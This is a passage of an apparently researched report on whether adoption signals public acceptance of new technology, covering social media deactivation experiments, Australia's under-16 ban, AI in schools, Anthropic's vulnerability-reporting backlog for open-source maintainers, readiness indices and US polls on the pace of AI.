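*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments meant to measure the difference between leaving a platform alone and leaving it together with other users. The experiments took place in the summer of 2023 with American college students. The main results come from 371 TikTok users, 336 students who did not use TikTok, 235 Instagram users and 25 students who did not use Instagram. The version in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that active users of a platform may prefer it not to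 exist.

The researchers first used a series of offers to find out how much money users would need to leave the platform for four weeks while everybody else stayed. A student who refused $40 but accepted $60, for example, counted as needing $50.

The rules gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw a payment at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it for leaving if it was higher than the amount they had said they would accept. The answer affected whether students were paid but not how much, so exaggerating could only make them miss a payment they would have been willing to take.

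Next, the researchers described a possible mass deactivation at the student's university. They would ask all the participating students to deactivate their accounts in return for payment, and they expected 90% to comply. They then asked how much this student would need to be paid to deactivate as well.

Finally, the researchers asked students whether all participants, themselves included, should leave the platform for four weeks or stay on it. One randomly selected student's choice would apply to everyone. The first choice involved no money for the person deciding. If a student chose for everyone to leave, the researchers offered them a random amount between $20 and $200 to let everyone stay, then raised or lowered the offer depending on the answer. A student who turned down $20 to keep everyone on TikTok was in effect paying $20 for everyone to leave. The researchers also asked a version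 of this question to students who did not use the platform.

The average answers were as follows:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs to leave if the others get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Amount a non-user would give up for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |
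| Share of users who would prefer everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

If a user demands $55 to give up TikTok, that figure measures how much better off they are using it than being off it while everyone else is on it. Finding out whether TikTok's existence benefits the user requires a comparison with a world in which nobody uses it.

Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value to a student of using TikTok when a share *X* of other students use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off it. Set the value of a world without TikTok, *u*(0, 0), at zero. The averages for TikTok users then give:

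- *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = $55, the value of using it rather than leaving alone.
- *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = −$24, the value of using it rather than having no TikTok on campus.
- *u*(0, *X*) = −$24 − $55 = −$79, the value of being off it while others are on it.

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is therefore $24 worse off using it, but would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave. Staying is $55 better than leaving alone. The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss of $53 for being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

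Students who did not use TikTok put the cost of its existence at $65, which roughly supports the $79 implied by users' answers. The corresponding figure for Instagram comes from only 25 people.

Students might have given such answers because they dislike technology companies, or because the questions steered them. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment on map and navigation apps with 272 users, who placed a large positive value on everyone keeping the apps. Among people who still used a platform they wanted gone, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users said fear of missing out was their main reason, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

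The answers about leaving with others give less reason to hope that students could escape the trap by agreement. Even if everyone else got the same request, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to leave. Many students seem to want the platform gone but would stay on it themselves while others left, perhaps because they enjoy being among the few who know what is happening there. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating and all of them end up worse off. A rule that binds everyone would work better than a voluntary pledge to quit, which students would be tempted to break from the first day.

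### Using a product and consenting to it

The experiment matters for release decisions because it bears on a common defence of them, that nobody has to use the product. On this view, adoption is a form of consent. People know their own lives better than a regulator does, and by continuing to open an app they could delete in seconds, they show that it is worth having. What they do is also better evidence than what they say in a survey, because they can complain without giving anything up. By this reasoning, a billion people who take up a developer's product have in effect voted for it.

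This argument is right for many products, including the map apps, but it is weaker for social media. About 90% of users wanted payment to leave, which appears to show acceptance, yet many of them would have preferred a campus without TikTok. A student can choose only whether to use the platform, and removing it from campus takes a collective decision. Students who stay off it have not consented to anything, and 83% of the non-users in the TikTok experiment would have given up money to make it go away. Using a product is therefore weak evidence that people accept its arrival, and no evidence that they authorised its release.

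Companies can also deepen the trap by making life without their product worse, which attracts customers without improving the product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X blocks full threads. They recommend that regulators look at features like these before considering broad restrictions on adults.

The experiment's clearest weakness is that the mass deactivation never took place. It required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and no university reached that number. The researchers acknowledge that their wording, which suggested the deactivation was likely, may come close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study thought there was about a 45% chance it would happen. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief probably did not cause the result.

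The answers also depend on how the researchers ask. When they simply asked whether users would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 46% in the experiment with money at stake. For TikTok the difference went the other way, with 33% saying yes compared with 60% in the experiment. That is still a lot of people using a product they wish did not exist, but it is not a majority.

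The participants were also unusual. They were students with an average age of 21, and 68% were women. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would have preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The trap is therefore smaller in a broader sample of students, but still present. It may be smaller still among older adults, who may care less about missing out. Some of the researchers also have an interest in the result because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups of people to take time away from social media together.

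The best defense of the platforms is that they provide real benefits. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at about $10, even though the average was negative. A ban would take something worthwhile from such people to help others. The experiment shows that counting users will not settle whose interests should come first, but it does not answer that question.

Addiction is a separate reason to doubt that use means consent. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song that addiction drives about a third of social media use. Better habits or a screen-time app might help with addiction, but they wouldn't help people in a collective trap, who may have perfect self-control but don't want to be the only person left out.

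### From mass adoption to a minimum age

If individuals cannot get out of the trap by themselves, they have to adapt collectively, and that happened slowly. Facebook opened to everybody in 2006, but the best evidence of its effects on students appeared only in 2022, although the students had answered the survey questions around the time Facebook arrived.

Schools responded by restricting phones, partly to reduce social media use. About 40% of the world's education systems had banned them by the end of 2024, and 34 US states and the District of Columbia had restricted or prohibited them in schools by early 2026. Nine states had passed laws on minors' use of social media itself by late 2025, some requiring parental permission and others limiting personalised feeds.

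Governments also went to court. In October 2023, dozens of US states sued Meta, accusing it of designing its platforms to keep children hooked. The Federal Trade Commission had sued the company in 2020 over its purchases of competitors, but Meta won that case.

Australia went furthest, passing a law in 2024 that requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The requirement took effect on 10 December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the public. That delay was shorter than the half-century Ogburn estimated for workers' compensation in the United States, but children born in 2006 were already adults when the requirement took effect.

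In principle, an age limit is a good answer to a collective trap. It applies to a whole group of friends at once and puts the duty on companies, so no child has to be the first to leave. But it only works if most of the group leaves.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15% and 19% said they used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% said they used somebody else's. Daily use was unchanged among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among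 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is conducting a larger, official evaluation with Stanford University that will follow more than 4,000 children, each with a parent or carer, for over two years. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report from that study, compares surveys from just before the law took effect with others three months later, and finds that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen. This is compatible with the Newcastle result, because a child who loses an account can still watch videos on a sister's.

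Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* reports that half of the children in the official study said a restricted platform they used had not yet asked them to verify their age. Parents also knew less than before about how their children used social media, especially parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. If children have moved to hidden or borrowed accounts, the law may have weakened parents' supervision while trying to add another defence. The regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, said that the law was "unwinding 20 years of social media entrenchment" and that its effects would take generations to measure. Her remark is close to Collingridge's point about the difficulty of acting late.

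By June 2026 the government wanted tougher enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026), and it later announced larger penalties. On the law's first anniversary, most children under 16 were still on social media, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), and further reforms were on the way. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reported that the government accused the platforms, which had opposed the law, of complying slowly to discourage other countries from adopting similar laws. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries had already moved towards doing so.

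Hardly any group of friends has left social media together yet, so the early results do not show that age limits fail to improve mental health. They do show a drawback of partial enforcement, because a 14-year-old who obeys the law while most classmates ignore it is in the position that TikTok users in the American experiment valued at −$79.

### The cycle of technology panics

All of this assumes that there was something to adapt to, which the psychologist Amy Orben gives a reason to doubt in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Few people now worry about radio, but similar fears later arose about television and video games, and then about smartphones and social media.

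Orben describes a repeating cycle in which a new technology becomes popular with young people and adults connect it to whatever seems to be going wrong with them. Politicians come under pressure to respond and turn to scientists. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with basic questions, such as whether people who use the technology more have worse health. Their results come slowly and contradict each other. Before they can agree, a newer technology appears and public concern moves to that. On this account, a society can go through alarm, hearings and new rules without ever establishing that the technology caused harm.

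Some of the recent evidence fits. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on a study of teenagers under a headline stating that time on social media does not increase their mental health problems. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* argued that public discussion had exaggerated the study's significance and that talk of a "moral panic" distracted from dangerous features of the products. But many specialists say that what young people do online matters more than how long they spend there. The Australian law, which has had only a slight effect on actual use, could also be a case of politicians acting on concern before they had an effective remedy.

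The World Happiness Report (2026) argues the opposite, that social media harms young people on the scale of whole populations. It finds "overwhelming evidence" of direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and compelling evidence of indirect harms such as depression. The two sides are partly discussing different harms. Sextortion can ruin one teenager's life while hardly changing the average mood of thousands, so studies of average hours of use and average mood would miss it.

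The experiments suggest that social media does some harm, but they don't support the most alarming claims. Braghieri and colleagues found an effect, and Allcott and colleagues found smaller ones in the same direction. Orben's account persuasively explains why this evidence came so late, and it is a good reason not to treat public alarm as proof of harm. It explains less about the collective trap. Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok are reporting what they want for themselves, and that preference counts even if the platform has no effect on their mental health.

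### What carries over to AI

If much of the pressure to use an AI system comes from other people's use, the number of users is poor evidence that they wanted it released. This could easily happen in competitive settings. For example, a job applicant who would rather write her own letters may use a chatbot because she thinks the other applicants do. Researchers could find out by asking applicants the questions that Bursztyn and colleagues put to students: how much they would have to be paid to give up AI while others kept using it, and how much they would pay for everyone to give it up. In a separate survey, the same researchers found that a large share of consumers would like companies to release new versions of some products less often. The same may be true of AI, where new versions arrive every few months, but the survey was hypothetical and did not ask about AI.

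Much of what people do with AI is very different from using TikTok, however. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a medical letter benefits just as much if the neighbours don't use one, and the neighbours don't feel left out. For uses like this, AI probably resembles the map apps, and the argument from adoption is much stronger.

Economists could study Facebook's effects because it spread gradually and a health survey was already running at colleges that did not yet have it. A developer or government could set up the same comparison on purpose by releasing an AI system to some regions or schools before others, and have the results within months instead of 18 years. It would need to measure people before the release and choose the order at random where possible. It would also need to make the comparison before everybody has the system, because after that there is no comparison group.

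But even a well-designed study of users would miss some of the most serious risks from AI. The social media experiments measured the moods of people who could report them afterwards. We can learn little from them about a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital, because the people harmed may never have used the model and the damage may happen all at once.

The remedies for social media also suit some AI systems better than others. Australia's law works through accounts, which companies control, and a government could require age checks for a hosted chatbot in much the same way. But a model with downloadable weights can run on a teenager's own computer without an account.

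## How people and institutions have adapted to AI already in use

By November 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years. The case for iterative deployment rests on the assumption that living with AI systems prepares people for later ones. If that is true, some of that preparation should be measurable by now. Tests of what people can do and counts of what institutions have done are better measures of it than surveys that ask people how prepared they feel.

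### What users understand

Most questionnaires on AI literacy ask people to rate themselves. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a knowledge test called AICOS, warns that such ratings capture only what people think they know. Earlier research often found little or no relation between self-rated and actual knowledge.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pooled three comparisons between self-rated and tested AI literacy and found a correlation of 0.055, which means that self-ratings explain about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The estimate is rough because all three comparisons come from one research programme and the range of uncertainty includes zero. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a mismatch between self-rated and tested literacy. Developers therefore can't take users' confidence as a sign that they understand the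 product.

The Italian survey *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that people who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) rated their own knowledge of language technology much higher than non-users rated theirs, by 0.64 to 0.93 standard deviations on most questions. The gap was only 0.22 standard deviations for telling AI text from human text, which both groups were unsure they could do.

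The survey's figures on training are more reliable, since people usually remember whether they took a course. About 51% of users had received no training, compared with 76% of non-users. According to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), 85% of American teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school. Many of the others may have taught themselves well, but use has spread faster than instruction, so much of the public's understanding depends on what people pick up from using AI.

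### Whether users recognise AI text

Recognising machine-written text is a good test of what people learn from using AI, because the task has right answers and regular users have seen plenty of examples.

The best evidence that using language models teaches people to recognize AI writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). Nine people judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of articles. The five who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 3.3% of the human articles for AI. The other four, who either did not use language models or used them only for other things, caught 56.7% and mistook 52.5%, which is close to guessing. The experienced group knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others treated any fancy word as suspicious.

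If a machine wrote 100 of the 1,000 articles a newspaper receives, readers as good as the experienced group would flag about 93 of those 100 and about 30 of the 900 human articles. About three-quarters of the articles they flagged would be machine-written. Readers like the inexperienced group would flag about 57 machine articles and 470 human ones, so only about 11% of the articles they flagged would be machine-written, compared with 10% if they picked articles at random.

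Nine people are far too few to represent the public, however, and people who pay close attention to language may be more likely to choose to write with AI. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested whether frequent users would do better and found no significant effect. It did find that people can learn to detect AI text, but one group in the experiment received feedback on its answers, while people reading an article online seldom find out who or what wrote it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier research finding that seeing more of a mix of human and AI content does not improve detection and may even make AI text seem more human.

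These results are compatible if the kind of exposure matters. People who edit a chatbot's drafts every day can learn to recognize its writing because they know which text it produced and see the same patterns repeatedly. People who use chatbots casually, or read AI text without knowing it, don't get that practice.

Newer evidence about readers in general is discouraging. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave almost identical ratings to news texts by people and by six language models, and did not reliably identify any model's output. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts, then fell after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. This is a problem for any defence that depends on vigilance, because tired readers who distrust everything will also reject true reports.

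Even the experienced group's skill may not last. A list of telltale words from early 2025 is useful only until developers train their models to stop overusing them, and then readers have to learn new signs.

### Skill with AI and skill without it

A student who writes a better essay with a chatbot is more productive but may not have learned anything. Schools have to care about both productivity and learning, and so does anyone who wants people to be able to check an AI system's work.

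*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, reviews research relevant to American schooling from kindergarten through high school. It drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added in the latest round, 201 had an experimental or similar design, and 32 of these met the reviewers' standard. Most of the studies of students took place in universities. Only five of the new studies, and none of the earlier ones, were of American schoolchildren using AI.

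The review found that AI seemed better for learning when students used it to understand new material than to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who used it mainly to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a similar finding by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that such gains often vanish and sometimes reverse once students lose access.

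But in other studies, American college students used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar subjects and then did better on tests they took without AI. In one of these studies, the students who learned most were already good at writing prompts and checking the answers. Early release may therefore help well-prepared people more than others, although the review found little evidence either way on whether AI widens educational inequality.

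Students often reported a better experience with AI even when they learned no more than others. This fits the weak relation between self-rated and tested knowledge, and it means that user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a product teaches anything.

School leaders who looked for answers in the wider literature could easily have been misled. Barshay (2026) describes in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* an audit of 39 studies that combined earlier results on AI in education. All of them reached a favourable conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. The Stanford review is more careful, but it relies mainly on papers that have not been peer reviewed, and an AI system did the first round of screening. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that even the more promising uses nearly all came with caveats.

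### School districts take AI away

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of those in the largest school system in the United States, according to *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026). High school students may use AI only for specific purposes. Hours after the announcement, Los Angeles banned AI on school devices for the whole 2026–27 school year. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reported that candidates for the Chicago school board were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

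These rules are a form of adaptation, since institutions changed their practice to reduce a harm they saw. They are also evidence about acceptance, because more than three years of exposure to chatbots had not made the districts more willing to have AI in the classroom. One parent quoted by Walker called today's children "the guinea pig generation". Parents who campaign on an issue are not a representative sample of all parents, but elected officials and candidates evidently thought the feeling was common enough to act on. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that the bans came as public concern was growing and districts were calling for more resources to use AI safely.

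Teachers had their own reasons to be wary of AI. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it made it harder to judge what students knew. More than half said their school had given them no guidance on handling it. Good guidance is harder to write than a ban, especially with so little research on schoolchildren. These bans may therefore partly reflect a lack of preparation for anything else.

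Bans may also come too late to work fully. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a student runs a search on a school laptop. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and maybe impossible. This is the entrenchment problem Collingridge described, and it developed in less than four years. Bans also have drawbacks. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that AI tools have real benefits for students with special needs and those learning English.

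### The race to repair software

The race to prepare for AI is easiest to see in software security, where both the flaws AI finds and the flaws people repair can be counted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws, and withheld it from the public. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders get ahead before other developers' models had the same abilities.

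Some large companies used the time to release more fixes or to release them more often. Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many fixes as usual. Oracle, a business software company, moved from quarterly to monthly fixes, according to The Next Web.

Adapting was harder for the people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. These maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's models scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for possible flaws. Outside security firms checked some of the results before reporting them to maintainers, but other results were sent without that check. A maintainer who accepts a report has to write and release a fix, which protects people only once they install it.

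Anthropic publishes a running count. Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The May figure for possible flaws comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
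| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

Over these 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. The total number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week, and the number of fixes by about 23. Like the banking regulator in the earlier example, maintainers received work faster than they could finish it. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

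That calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because some reports are wrong or concern minor problems. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic by early November. He concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. Claude's severity ratings were also too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, where both ratings were available, Anthropic's Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

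Poireault's article gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with another 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to two ways of counting. The lower figure includes only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. The higher figure, 629, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, so it is the better measure of repair. Even by that count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known fix. Neither figure includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products, so the ledger mostly covers the defenders with the least money and staff.

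The main bottleneck is human attention. By November, outside firms had checked only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic said it had confirmed others that it lacked the capacity to report. In October it began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. This moves the checking to people who were already overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving too many to handle privately. Anthropic's policy is to try to agree with maintainers on a sustainable pace before sending many reports.

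How much this backlog matters depends on how often attackers exploit the flaws in it. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. This may be because the advance warning worked or because most of these flaws were of little use to an attacker, and the count doesn't show which. It also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

The small share of flaws that attackers exploit is less reassuring if the total number of flaws keeps growing. VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published across all software in 2026 by early November. If attackers exploited 1% of flaws, an increase from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. Defenders would then need twice the capacity to repair the right flaws just to keep people as safe as before.

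Advance warning also helps only the people who get it. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but points out that medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems were less likely to benefit. The people harmed if one of those systems fails will have had no say in who got the model first. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reported that Anthropic had widened defenders' access in October, but that fixing bugs was still the hard part.

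### What readiness indices count

Governments and international organisations also try to measure readiness directly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the best-known measure, the AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 economies in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Its indicators include years of schooling and the share of people covered by social safety nets.

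These things matter for adaptation, since a worker who loses a job to AI is better off in a country with unemployment benefits. But the index mainly describes conditions that might help people adapt, and doesn't test whether they have. A country with fast internet and modern laws could score highly even if its citizens did no better than chance at recognising AI text. The index also gives each country one score for AI in general, although readiness depends on the system.

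Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a more specific assessment for public bodies. Before deploying a system, an institution would check five things:

- whether it has a way to approve the system and fit it into daily work;
- whether it can obtain and share the necessary data;
- whether qualified people are available to review the system's results and act on them;
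- whether there is money to keep it running after the trial;
- whether its use is legal, including rules on consent and privacy.

The proposal grew out of two projects in a large public school system. Both systems worked well enough to try, but they stalled because the institutions around them were not ready. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need help. The developers had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six months longer because they had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The other analyses children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score and a clear way to refer the child to a specialist.

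An institution can use the answers to stop a project, limit it to a trial or allow wider use. They are more useful than a national score because they concern one system in one place and come early enough to change the decision. Legara and colleagues acknowledge that two cases cannot show that the five checks predict success. They deliberately leave out public trust because, they argue, a project team can't do much about it before a launch. That is reasonable for a school official with a deadline, but it means a school could pass all five checks while parents firmly opposed the project. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has developed a social readiness label that relies on the judgement of members of the public instead.

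### The missing comparison group

Even good measurements of adaptation may not show whether release caused it. Oracle might have sped up its fixes anyway, as rival models improved. If AI literacy rises over the next few years, the cause may be schools rather than chatbots. Facebook reached some colleges before others, so Braghieri and colleagues could compare colleges that had it with those that didn't yet. But ChatGPT became available to most of the world within a short time, so researchers can usually compare only the periods before and after its release.

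One of the studies in the Stanford review avoided this difficulty by using records from an online mathematics platform. Some practice problems on the platform consisted of text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others used graphs, which they could not. Relative to graph problems, students spent less time on text problems after ChatGPT's release and did worse on them in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. A general decline in effort or teaching quality would probably have affected both kinds. The comparison is good evidence that the release changed how students practised and reduced what they learned from practice, although it doesn't measure what they may have gained from AI elsewhere.

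Similar comparisons are possible for other kinds of preparation. If Anthropic has more confirmed flaws than it can report, it could randomize the order of some less urgent reports and see whether earlier warning leads to earlier repair. To study the school restrictions, researchers could compare students in Los Angeles with those in similar districts that still allow AI, using tests taken without it. They would need scores from before the moratorium and a way to account for AI use at home, which the moratorium does not cover. It lasts a single school year, so there may be little time to collect the evidence.

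## Opinion surveys: what the public thinks and how firmly

In at least five national polls in 2026, most Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow it down. The majorities ranged from 55% to 77% (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). These polls cover more people than any other evidence on whether the public accepts the arrival of new AI systems. The 22-point range is wide, and much of it seems to come from differences in the questions.

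### Five polls on the pace of AI

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI in the United States moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, right pace 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
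| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should US AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
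| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, right pace 21%, too slowly 1% |

Fox News, AP-NORC and The Economist asked people how fast AI is moving, while CBS News and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to keep going, for instance because they worry about China.

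None of the five polls asked about a release decision. They show a general unease, which is only indirect evidence of what the public thinks about release, because a developer could slow down its research and still release everything it had built.

### Why Quinnipiac and CBS News differ

Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down, and CBS News found 55% about a week earlier. Each poll has a margin of error because it reached only some of the population. For the difference between two independent polls, the margins combine as follows:

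√(3.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.3 points

If the two pollsters had asked the same question of the same population, their results would have differed by more than 4.3 points only about one time in 20. The actual gap is five times that large, so sampling error cannot explain it.

A sudden change in opinion is also unlikely. AP-NORC polled on almost the same days as Quinnipiac and found 64%. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, the same figure as in October.

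Another difference is that Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov uses an online panel that people sign up for. But YouGov also ran the Economist poll that found 71%, so its panel does not seem especially relaxed about AI.

The remaining difference is the wording. CBS News gave no reason for any of its options, while Quinnipiac gave a reason for stopping and for slowing down but not for its other two options. The words "until their safety can be evaluated" suggest that nobody has evaluated it yet, so respondents who prefer the current pace may feel they are voting against safety checks.

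The individual answers fit this explanation. Support for slowing down was only 4 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll than in the CBS News poll, but support for stopping was 18 points higher. The CBS News wording, to stop development, sounds permanent, while Quinnipiac's wording, to stop until someone has checked the systems, describes a temporary pause that many more people can agree to.

The phrase may therefore account for most of the 22 points, though the polls also differ in other ways, such as Quinnipiac's reference to "powerful" systems. A pollster could measure the effect directly by including the phrase for a random half of the sample. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

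### Reasons and costs inside the question

Other pollsters have also included reasons in the answers they offer. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The alternative was to develop it quickly and accept mistakes, and few people will choose an option that includes mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Fox News offered voters a careful approach to manage risks or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. When Fox News asked its plainer question a month later, 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Roughly a fifth of voters seem to favour care in principle but not object to the present speed.

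The question closest to an actual release decision comes from Demand Progress, an American campaign group. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. 79% of voters said yes, according to the group's *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People*. In the published results, the question just before this one is about whether people might soon use AI in dangerous ways, such as developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Anyone who had just thought about that was probably readier to demand proof of safety. The question also did not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it.

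In the same poll, 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress, 22 points below the support recorded when no slowdown was mentioned. The gap may be due more to the word "government" than to the prospect of slower progress, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

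Estimates of how many Americans fear human extinction from AI vary even more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, The Argument, an American magazine, had asked registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 27% thought so (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Both figures can be right, because people can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a terrible outcome they think is unlikely. Campaigners and companies could each quote the figure that suits their case.

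Some features of public opinion stay the same when the wording changes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys, and in all of them more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random-sample survey. The share with a positive view of AI depended heavily on the answer options. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, let people say they were equally excited and concerned, 37% did, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good.

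### Growing concern since 2021

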